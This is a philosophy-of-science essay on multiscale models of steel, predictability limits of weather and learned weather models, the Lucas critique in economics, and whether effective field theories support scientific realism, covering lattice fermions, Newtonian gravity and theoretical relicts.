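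Batterman and Green say that a model built directly from atoms would give the wrong values for steel's elastic properties. This is truer of strength than of stiffness. Ordinary structural steel and steels several times stronger all have a stiffness of around 200 gigapascals, because stiffness depends mostly on the bonds between atoms. Strength depends much more on defects and grains. Bone, their other example, is similar. They mention a calculation that predicts bone's stiffness from its smallest constituents in five steps, but predicting fractures requires information about larger structures. An older person's bone can be as dense as a younger person's and still break more easily because the network of struts inside it is more open.

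### Explaining dislocations from the atoms up

The defects that most affect steel's strength are dislocations, lines along which the regular arrangement of atoms is disturbed. Permanently bending a perfect crystal would require sliding a whole plane of atoms over the next one at once, which in iron would take a stress of roughly 13 gigapascals. Ordinary steel yields at about a hundredth of that because a dislocation lets the plane slip one row at a time, much as a heavy carpet can be moved by pushing a wrinkle across it. Moving dislocations also absorb energy that might otherwise break the bonds between atoms. Steel can become brittle where hard regions of cementite, a compound of iron and carbon, block the dislocations.

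In the multiscale argument, Batterman and others conclude from such cases that reduction fails. Franklin agrees that methodological reductionism is bad advice here, because a materials scientist who scaled up from a perfect lattice would get the wrong answer. But Franklin thinks the lattice can still explain why a model of dislocations works.

In the model Franklin uses, the width of a dislocation is a compromise between two energies. Atoms out of line with their neighbours across the slip plane cost energy, which favours a narrow dislocation. Stretching the crystal on either side also costs energy, which favours a wide one. The balance depends on few details of the atoms. The stress needed to move the dislocation is approximately

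σ = [2μ/(1 − ν)] × exp[−2πd/(b(1 − ν))],

where μ is the material's resistance to shearing, ν measures how much it narrows when stretched, d is the distance between neighbouring slip planes, and b is the distance the atoms shift in one step. With ν = 0.3, the stress is 0.00036μ if d/b is 1 and 0.013μ if d/b is 0.6, which is 36 times as much. Metals tend to have a high d/b, so dislocations move easily and the metal bends. In ceramics d/b is low, and the material usually breaks first.

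This explains the mesoscale variables without replacing them. Franklin doesn't derive the strength of a railway track, and some of the constants in such models come from experiments or from models at other scales. Zepeda-Ruiz, Stukowski and colleagues (2019) took the bottom-up approach further in *Metal hardening in atomistic detail*. They used supercomputers to simulate seven aluminium crystals being stretched, and specified only how the atoms interact. They wanted to explain why many metals harden in three stages, in which the resistance to stretching rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

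The simulated curves had the same shapes as those from a 1975 experiment on copper, although the simulated crystals stretched about ten billion times as fast. Crystals hardened in stages when they rotated as they stretched, but not when they kept their orientation. One crystal rotated in the direction seen in experiments, which the standard geometrical analysis had failed to predict. But the simulated stresses differed in size from the measured ones, and the researchers had supplied some of the mesoscale structure themselves by starting with crystals that contained dislocations. Engineers who plan how to roll or forge metal still use models based on measurements.

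Other researchers use atomic simulations to correct mesoscale models. *Enhanced mobility of dislocation network nodes and its effect on dislocation multiplication* (2022) compares a simulation of atoms in tantalum with one that tracks only dislocations, under the same loads. Where the two disagree, the researchers look for a missing mechanism and add it to the dislocation model as a new rule. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate the energies of dislocations. A model based on these energies reproduced the trends in measured yield stress. In both cases, the scientists needed the concept of a dislocation to know what information to look for at the atomic scale.

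In his 2023 comments, *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, the philosopher James Woodward explains why the middle scale is often a good place to start. The behavior of the whole may depend on how its units connect, which nobody can learn by studying one unit or a few. Woodward argues that even if a calculation from atoms to dislocations could be combined with one from dislocations to beams, so that the result skipped the middle, this wouldn't explain why scientists don't skip it in practice.

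Woodward also defines autonomy by a version of screening off, and treats it as a matter of degree. A theory can fail this test by leaving out larger-scale factors as well as smaller-scale ones. For example, tumours depend partly on the stiffness of the surrounding tissue, so a theory of cancer that mentioned only genes would be incomplete.

Batterman's stronger claim is that derivations from atoms can't explain why different materials behave alike. Elay Shech doubts this in *Review of Robert W. Batterman's A Middle Way*, because deriving the same behaviour from two different sets of atoms seems to show that the differences don't matter. Iron and aluminium both obey Newton's laws of motion at everyday scales, and explaining this doesn't seem to require any mesoscale structure. The multiscale argument is therefore good advice about where to begin, but it doesn't show that the behaviour of steel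 is independent of its atoms.

### Errors that spread upwards

Defects in a steel beam mostly stay small unless the beam is close to breaking, but small disturbances in the atmosphere regularly grow into large ones. Franklin notes that chaotic systems can lack even the kind of autonomy that unnatural theories keep, because predicting them may require knowing their exact starting state.

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Exponential growth alone sets no fixed limit to forecasting. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state ten times as precisely always extends the forecast by 6.6 days. Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that the atmosphere may have such a limit, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

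A simplified version of the argument treats the air as eddies of many sizes. An error in one eddy spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time the smaller one takes to turn. In many turbulent flows, an eddy's speed grows as the cube root of its size L, so the turning time τ grows as L^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63. An error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies therefore reaches size L after

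T = τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 2.7τ.

The prediction limit is finite, however small the initial error is. If winds typically differ by 10 metres per second between points 1,000 kilometres apart, eddies of 10,000 kilometres take 5.4 days to turn and can be predicted at most 14.5 days ahead. Perfect measurements of every motion larger than 10 kilometres would allow predictions nearly that far ahead, and measuring all the smaller motions too would add only about three and a half hours.

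Lorenz's own calculation gave predictability limits of about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. These limits depend on how much energy the small eddies have. Aircraft measurements support the assumed distribution of energy at scales below a few hundred kilometres, but at larger scales the energy falls off more steeply, so the calculation above is only a rough guide. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the limit with detailed global models. They put the useful range of forecasts at about ten days and found that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend that range by up to five days.

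The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Paris three weeks from now, but can say that July will probably be warmer than January. Seasonal averages depend on sunlight, oceans and other slowly changing conditions, and small disturbances barely change them. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report how often each outcome occurs.

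### Forecasts without equations of motion

Until recently, the best global weather forecasts all came from computers that solved the equations for air, heat and moisture. Learned models are instead trained on about forty years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead from its present state. Repeating this step produces longer forecasts.

These models now rival and often beat the physics-based ones. In a December 2024 paper, Ilan Price and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead, was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model alongside its physics-based one and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext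 2, which it said beat its previous model on 99.9% of combinations of variable and forecast time.

This is good evidence that people can predict the weather without deriving their forecast from the laws of motion, but not that they can do without those laws altogether. Most learned models train on a reconstruction of past weather that scientists made by combining observations with a physics-based model. Many also take their starting state from a physics-based system.

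A learned model can also miss physics that its accuracy scores don't test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig ran one such model from two very slightly different starting states. The difference grew more slowly than it does in physics-based models, so the learned model wrongly implied that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. This makes a 2025 experiment by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim hard to interpret. They adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, a learned model, until its forecasts matched what later happened, and the forecasts remained skillful beyond 30 days. The same adjusted states improved a different learned model's forecasts much less, and that improvement peaked at four days. Some of the adjustments had therefore compensated for GraphCast's errors.

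Rare events are a more practical problem. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, from one version's training data. That version forecast ordinary global weather about as well as the version trained on all the data, but it couldn't accurately forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

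Other versions were trained on data that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, so the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it couldn't extend what it had learned about weak storms to much stronger ones. A physics-based model doesn't need examples of strong storms, because its equations cover strong and weak winds alike, although it has errors too. Sun and colleagues tested one model, but they expect the result to apply to others that learn similarly.

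An average score can therefore fail to show where a learned model stops being valid. FourCastNet's scores for global weather, for example, did not show this limit in advance. With an effective field theory (EFT), physicists can partly anticipate the limit by power counting, because the first neglected term grows as the energy approaches the cutoff.

### Regularities that fail when people use them

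People, unlike the atmosphere, change their behaviour in response to published forecasts. The economist Robert Lucas used this to object to the large economic models of his time. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), he argued that these models described how people had behaved under past policies. People choose what to do partly by considering what governments are likely to do, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

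The standard example is the Phillips curve, a tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose unemployment u, in per cent, depends on the gap between actual inflation π and the inflation people expect, πᵉ:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

Unexpected inflation can reduce unemployment, for example because firms' prices rise before wages do. If inflation has varied around 2% for years and people expect 2%, the data will fit the rule u = 6 − 0.5π, where u is unemployment and π is inflation, both in percent. A government that trusts this rule might raise inflation to 6% permanently and expect unemployment to fall to 3%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, because the rule held only while they expected 2%.

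Something similar happened in the United States, where inflation rose from about 5.5% in 1969 to about 9% in 1975, while unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5%. Rising oil prices contributed, so this wasn't a clean test of Lucas's argument. But Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment wouldn't last.

This failure differs from that of a weather forecast because a forecaster who knew everyone's exact state in 1965 could still go wrong by assuming that the old rule would hold under a new policy. Fitted rules can still work well as long as policy stays roughly the same, so policy is part of their domain of validity.

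Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a new policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the technology firms use. Many economists followed his advice, and central banks now use models in which households and firms plan ahead. These models are only partly reductionist, because their households are highly simplified. A typical model has one representative household in place of millions of different ones, and nobody derives its preferences from psychology. The model may also leave out ways that real people's preferences change.

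Models built from individual behaviour do not always predict better. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) tested whether models stayed stable when American monetary policy changed. They found that some forward-looking models, which were supposed to survive such changes, were less stable than older models based on past patterns. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak (2010) found that a leading model built from individual behaviour forecast about as well as the Federal Reserve's staff and a purely statistical model. But all three forecast inflation and growth poorly, in a period when neither varied much.

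Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi (2022) tested the same leading model by randomly swapping its data series, so that it might receive hours worked in place of inflation. The fit often became only slightly worse, and in many cases it improved, even on data the model hadn't seen. If a model fits swapped data this well, a good fit to the correctly labelled data is weak evidence that it captures the lasting features of people's behaviour.

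These results show that building a model from individuals doesn't guarantee that its constants will stay the same when policy changes. They don't refute Lucas's critique, because a statistical model may be better at forecasting under an unchanged policy and still be useless for predicting the effect of a new one.

Woodward thinks these models failed to predict financial collapses and recessions partly because they leave out the banks, housing markets and other institutions between individuals and the whole economy. Before the recession that began in 2007, for example, many people expected house prices in different parts of the United States to move independently. Suppose there are 20 regions, each with a one in ten chance that prices fall. If the regions are independent, the chance that prices fall in at least half of them is about one in 140,000. If they all move together, it is one in ten.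 Nobody could find this difference by studying a typical household more closely, or by averaging the risk across regions. Woodward suggests modelling the links between institutions directly, but admits that perhaps no approach will do much better.

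## How far to believe what an effective theory says exists

A theory can keep making good predictions long after scientists have given up its account of what the world contains. In 1823 Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects. He derived them by treating light as vibrations of the ether, an elastic substance that was thought to fill all space. Physicists gave up the ether early in the twentieth century, but lens makers still use Fresnel's equations, which give a reflection of 4% for light that hits ordinary glass head-on.

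Scientific realists hold that we should believe our best theories are approximately true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe directly. They often add that the success of these theories would otherwise be a miracle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*. Critics reply with the pessimistic meta-induction, which Larry Laudan put in its best-known form in 1981. They argue that scientists ended up rejecting what many successful theories centrally claimed about what exists, and will probably do the same with today's theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford later added that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that would replace their own, and are probably failing to think of some now.

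Many realists reply that we should believe only the parts of a theory that its success depends on. Fresnel's success depended on his equations, not on the ether. But this is much easier to see now than in 1823, when most physicists thought a wave needed some substance to travel through. Stanford therefore asks realists for a rule they can use to identify those parts before anyone replaces the theory.

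### Claims that survive changes at short distances

Williams (2019), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, and James Fraser (2018) find such a rule in effective field theories (EFTs). An EFT has a cutoff, so physicists know in advance where to stop trusting it. They can then vary what happens beyond the cutoff by moving it, imposing it differently, adding heavy particles or changing the symmetries there. The renormalisation group (RG) shows which claims about longer distances change as a result. Williams and Fraser would believe the claims that stay the same and that the theory's predictions depend on. A future theory that differs from ours only beyond the cutoff will have to agree with these claims.

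Williams gives the example of a field defined only at the points of a grid in space and time. Only turns of 90 degrees leave the grid unchanged, so it has preferred directions, which conflicts with special relativity. But the terms responsible for the conflict shrink as a power of the grid spacing divided by the distance being studied. If the spacing is the Planck length, 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the distance is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton, the terms are smaller by a factor of at least 10²⁰. A physicist who calculates with such a grid therefore has no reason to believe that space has preferred directions.

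This example works partly because the grid treats time the same way as space. In 2004 John Collins and colleagues showed that a preferred state of rest at the Planck length would generally cause violations of relativity of around 1% at ordinary energies, unless the constants were very finely tuned. Experiments rule out violations that large. Physicists therefore have to check which short-distance changes are harmless.

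Williams also borrows a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who would accept something as real if people can detect or derive it in several independent ways. Jean Perrin argued for molecules in this way, using different kinds of experiments to work out how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains and finding that the answers agreed. The comparison with the RG is imperfect because Perrin's experiments could easily have disagreed if there were no molecules, whereas the different ways of imposing a cutoff are all calculations within quantum field theory.

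### Successors of a different kind

Ruetsche (2018) argues in *Renormalization Group Realism* that this strategy only shifts the pessimist's doubts to the space of possible theories within which the RG makes its comparisons. That space usually contains theories with the same fields and symmetries. If the true theory lies outside it, nothing in the calculation shows that our present beliefs will survive.

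Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, illustrates the objection with Newton's law of gravity. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the law implied. They could have added correction terms that fade with distance from the Sun, and every such law would have approximated Newton's at large distances. (In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the power of the distance from 2 to 2.00000016.) But general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, has different symmetries and no force of gravity. Planets instead follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime.

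Even so, part of Newton's theory survived. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, treats the theory as effective by multiplying the usual force by a series,

1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …,

where r is the distance between two bodies and experiments determine the other constants. General relativity later implied that r₀ is about 3 kilometres for the Sun. Mercury is about 58 million kilometres away, so r₀/r is about one part in 20 million. An astronomer in 1890 who believed only that Newton's formula was extremely accurate at that distance was right. One who also believed that a force reaches across empty space was wrong, and no study of the correction terms would have revealed the mistake. The strategy therefore protects equations and numbers better than it protects beliefs about what exists.

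One way to answer Ruetsche is to show that the space of theories is very wide. Steven Weinberg argued that any quantum theory will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies if it respects relativity and distant experiments don't affect each other. This would cover many theories that nobody has thought of. But physicists call Weinberg's claim a folk theorem because nobody has proved it, and Freeborn points out that a sceptic can doubt its assumptions too. The claim also doesn't guarantee that the low-energy theory is the one we have now.

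Freeborn finds the same limit in sloppy models, whose predictions depend on only a few combinations of their constants. If new measurements change only the other, sloppy combinations of the 48 constants in the growth-factor model, the predictions will hardly change. Biologists might instead switch to a known rival with 70 constants. A simplified model survives this switch if it is also a simplification of the rival. But sloppiness doesn't ensure that it would survive a switch to a model nobody has conceived of. A constant that survives can also change its meaning. In the simplified model, one constant looks like the rate at which one protein acts directly on another, but in the full model it summarises a chain of four reactions.

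*A Problem of Scale* (Ruetsche 2025) questions the RG argument from another direction, by examining how physicists show that non-renormalisable terms fade at low energies. The constants in front of these terms have different units, so physicists multiply each by a power of the cutoff to make it a pure number. For a term of dimension six, they multiply by the cutoff squared. If they then lower the cutoff tenfold, the pure number falls a hundredfold, even if the original constant hasn't changed. Ruetsche doubts that a step taken for convenience can support so much of the explanation. This is a fair question about the standard presentation, but the fading is not just a matter of units. Fermi's theory leaves out the W boson, which changes the predicted rate of muon decay by only about one part in a million but causes much larger errors at higher energies.

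### The physics of everyday life

The physicist Sean Carroll, Parola's co-author on emergence, draws a much bolder conclusion from effective field theory. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that we already know all the laws of physics that underlie everyday life, namely the Standard Model and general relativity for weak gravity. He doesn't claim that these laws are final, or that anyone can use them to explain biology or economics. The laws don't cover dark matter, the centres of black holes or the beginning of the universe.

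The argument is that an unknown particle could affect a table or a cell only by interacting with the electrons, protons and neutrons inside it. In quantum field theory, a particle that can bounce off an electron can also appear when an electron meets its antiparticle, and the strengths of the two processes are related, so physicists have looked for such particles in colliders. For example, measurements of Z boson decays give 2.996 ± 0.007 kinds of light neutrino, which rules out a fourth of the usual kind. Any particles still undiscovered must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter in daily life. A new long-range force could be detected without a collider. Experiments with delicate pendulums have ruled out any new force between ordinary objects that is as strong as gravity and has a range of more than about 40 micrometres.

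Carroll's conclusion would fail if quantum field theory failed under everyday conditions. For example, an extra force might act only in large assemblies such as brains, as Carroll and Parola imagined, and no collider experiment would reveal it. This is Ruetsche's objection again, since the inference from colliders to brains holds only for theories of a certain kind. But there is no evidence for such a force, and quantum theory has passed precise tests on molecules and solids as well as on single particles. Carroll's claim is also safer than most realist claims because it concerns which laws hold within a tested range. Newton's formula, for example, is still as accurate as it ever was at Mercury's distance, although physicists no longer believe in the gravitational force it describes.

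### What is left to believe in

A realist who accepts the strategy of Williams and Fraser must still say which things the surviving claims describe. Fraser suggests starting with correlations, which measure how strongly the values of a field at two distant places vary together. Rivat objects that correlations aren't strictly invariant, because the RG generally multiplies them by factors that depend on how a physicist has written the theory. Rivat also objects that someone who doubts that unobservable things exist could accept every correlation as a summary of possible measurements.

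Particles seem more substantial. Williams argues that anyone who believes in quarks must also believe in protons and neutrons, because quarks can't be more than about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart without forming such composites. Experimenters prepare and detect the composites, and use them to explain their results. Rivat objects that moving from one scale to another mixes different kinds of particle states, except for particles that are far apart and no longer interacting. Electrons and protons are often in that condition, though quarks never are, and the masses and charges of electrons and protons don't depend on anyone's choice of method. Electrons and protons are therefore among the safest things to believe in, but this leaves a realist without an account of what happens when particles interact.

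Rivat thinks continuous fields are otherwise the best candidates, because they stay the same when physicists change their methods. But a continuous field has a value at every point, however close together the points are, so most of its description concerns distances at which the theory is unreliable. Rivat compares a grid of 64 points with a grid of 49 points and with a continuum. The two grids are much more alike than either is like the continuum, which has infinitely many more points. If the theory is reliable only down to some distance, believing literally in the continuous field adds infinitely many unsupported claims. Rivat concludes that this belief isn't even approximately true.

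This seems too strict if it means that nothing true remains. Water is made of separate molecules, but an engineer who gives its density at every point in a pipe is right about every volume large enough to contain many of them. Rivat ends by suggesting something similar, that we call a description true or false only relative to a range of scales. Realists normally call a claim true or approximately true without this restriction, so Rivat's suggestion would change what they mean by truth.

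### Fermions on a grid

If believing in continuous fields commits a realist to too much, a grid of points might describe more exactly what the realist should believe in. A finite grid would also make the troublesome infinite sums finite, which would solve a mathematical problem, since nobody has given a fully rigorous definition of the Standard Model in continuous spacetime. But grids cause difficulties for fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks.

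A massless fermion should have an energy proportional to its momentum k. In the simplest version on a grid with spacing a, in units where momentum is an inverse length, the energy is instead

E = sin(ak)/a.

For ak = 0.1 the two differ by less than 0.2%. But the sine also falls to zero at ak = π, which produces a second particle that takes almost no energy to create. This particle has the opposite handedness, or chirality, a property related to the direction in which a particle spins. Each dimension of the grid doubles the number of particles, so a four-dimensional grid has 16 instead of the intended one. Researchers call the other 15 doublers or mirror fermions.

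The philosopher Doreen Fraser argued that a theory on a grid, taken at face value, implies that space itself is a grid. Since nobody believes this, she thought such theories unfit to tell us what exists. Williams thinks the mistake is taking everything in the mathematics at face value, and uses the doublers to show how to be more selective. Their number and masses depend on the method. Kenneth Wilson's method gives them masses of at least about 2/a, which for a spacing of 10⁻¹⁶ metres is about 4 GeV, more than four times the mass of a proton. Another method, which uses staggered fermions, leaves four particles instead of 16. Every method includes the particle the physicist wanted, so Williams believes in that one and not in the doublers.

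Rivat (2025), in *Still no peace on the lattice*, replies that a grid can differ from a continuous theory even at low energies. On a grid with spacing a, momentum is conserved only up to multiples of 2π/a. So in the simplest version, two particles with almost no momentum can collide and produce two doublers, which are extra particles introduced by the grid, each with a momentum near π/a. Wilson's method prevents this, but at every grid spacing it breaks chiral symmetry, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles separately. It also shifts quark masses by an amount that grows as the grid gets finer, so researchers have to adjust a constant to cancel the shift.

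Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. No theory of fermions on a regular grid can combine interactions that fade quickly with distance, the correct behaviour at long distances, ordinary chiral symmetry and an absence of doublers. The handedness of particles also affects measurements. In the continuous theory, a quantum effect that violates chiral symmetry accounts for how fast the neutral pion decays into two photons, and the doublers would cancel that effect exactly.

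Rivat accepts that grids can give good numerical approximations, but objects to using one to state precisely what a continuous theory describes, as some philosophers had proposed. Even a very fine grid has a finite number of points in any finite region and allows only turns of 90 degrees. Rivat admits relying on grids too quickly in earlier work.

Williams's advice not to believe in doublers survives this criticism, because they still depend on the method. But a realist can use the advice only to decide what to leave out. It doesn't describe exactly what remains, and Rivat gives good reasons to think that a grid doesn't either. The problem is most serious for the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. *Symmetric mass generation and the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem* (Golterman and Shamir, 2026) discusses a current attempt to solve it, in which interactions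 would give the unwanted fermions mass without breaking the symmetry.

Butterfield supposes that the theorem's conditions hold in nature, that all the evidence confirms our theory of fermions, and that the theory conflicts with no other, even at distances too small to test. A realist should then conclude that spacetime is continuous, because a grid would produce extra particles that nobody has observed. We can't yet draw this conclusion, because nobody has reconciled the theory with gravity at the Planck length.

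### Realism without the renormalisation group

Butterfield welcomes effective field theory but denies that scientific realism needed rescuing. Williams had claimed that many philosophers interpret a theory by assuming that it is true and complete at every distance. Butterfield calls this a straw man, because those philosophers never intended so strong a requirement. He is partly right, since Williams acknowledges that they know our theories fail at short distances. But several of these philosophers did define interpretation as saying what the world would be like if the theory were true, and Doreen Fraser's argument about grids shows what can follow from that definition.

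Butterfield also calls the pessimistic meta-induction a "paper tiger". Drawing on the philosophers Howard Stein and Wayne Myrvold, Butterfield argues that past scientists carefully separated what they had established from what they were guessing or using as an aid to thought. On this account, it is hard to find anything that scientists widely regarded as firmly established and later rejected.

The ether is a difficult case for this view. In 1878 James Clerk Maxwell wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance fills the space between the planets and stars, though he was careful about how it might work. If one of the best physicists of the century could be this confident and wrong, scientists' own sense of what they have established is not a sufficient guide to what exists.

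Butterfield is more convincing about particular discoveries, such as the chemical structure of insulin, which Butterfield considers as permanently established as the fact that grass is green. (Butterfield gives insulin 52 amino acids in a ring, but human insulin has 51, in two linked chains.) Chemists have worked out the order of the amino acids and built the molecule from its parts, and doctors have used it to treat patients. A discovery about quarks is unlikely to overturn this, and we don't need the RG to see why. Something can exist without being fundamental, and we can refer to it even if our words for it are inexact.

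Butterfield acknowledges that this modest realism leaves open whether quantum field theory is about fields, particles or something else. It also leaves the measurement problem unsolved, which is why a measurement has one definite result when the equations give a combination of several. Ladyman and Lorenzetti say in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism* that other philosophers have developed an effective realism about ordinary quantum mechanics and think it is compatible with all the main realist answers to this problem.

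### What to keep from replaced theories

Opticians still use light rays, and engineers still talk about the flow of heat, although physicists have replaced the theories that treated these as basic. Nobody uses phlogiston anymore, the substance that burning materials were supposed to release. In *Theoretical Relicts*, Robertson and Wilson (2023) ask which of these a realist should believe in.

Reductions between theories can be divided into two kinds. In a horizontal reduction, a new theory explains why an old one was approximately right about the same phenomena, as special relativity does for Newton's mechanics at low speeds. People usually conclude that the old theory's entities were only useful fictions. In a vertical reduction, a higher-level theory leaves out detail and describes a different aspect of the same system, as fluid mechanics does for a large collection of molecules. In this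 case, people usually still believe the higher-level entities exist.

Robertson and Wilson propose turning some horizontal reductions into vertical ones. Scientists can reinterpret an old theory as a more abstract description with a restricted domain, then ask whether its entities still explain something better than the new theory's entities do. If they do, a realist should keep believing in them. Light rays pass this test because they explain where a lens forms an image without any account of photons. Metals gain weight when they burn, although they were supposed to lose phlogiston, so phlogiston theory has no successful reduction to reinterpret and the test doesn't apply.

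The proposal is close to the pattern view, but it requires explanation as well as prediction. Its weakness is that people can disagree about which explanation is best. Newton's force of gravity is an awkward case because engineers routinely use it to explain the paths of satellites. On Robertson and Wilson's test, a realist might have to accept that this force exists as a higher-level entity, even though general relativity has no such force.

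Realists who keep entities at several levels need to explain how the levels are related. Some philosophers appeal to grounding, in which one fact holds in virtue of a deeper one, but McKenzie argues that grounding doesn't fit successive effective theories. Philosophers usually say that only facts can ground or be grounded. But Fermi's theory of the weak force implies that four particles interact at a single point, while in the Standard Model a W boson travels between two points. Strictly, the point interaction isn't a fact, so nothing can ground it. The Standard Model is probably only approximate too, so it's doubtful that its own claims about the W are exactly true.

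Grounding is also supposed to run in one direction, from the deeper fact to the shallower one, but physicists can sometimes use the RG to calculate short-distance constants from long-distance ones. A defender of grounding could reply that this shows only the order in which people learn things. The defender could also restate Fermi's claim with a margin of error, for example that muons decay at a certain rate to within one part in a thousand. That fact may well hold because of deeper facts about the weak force, but it is about how often muons decay and no longer about four particles meeting at a point.
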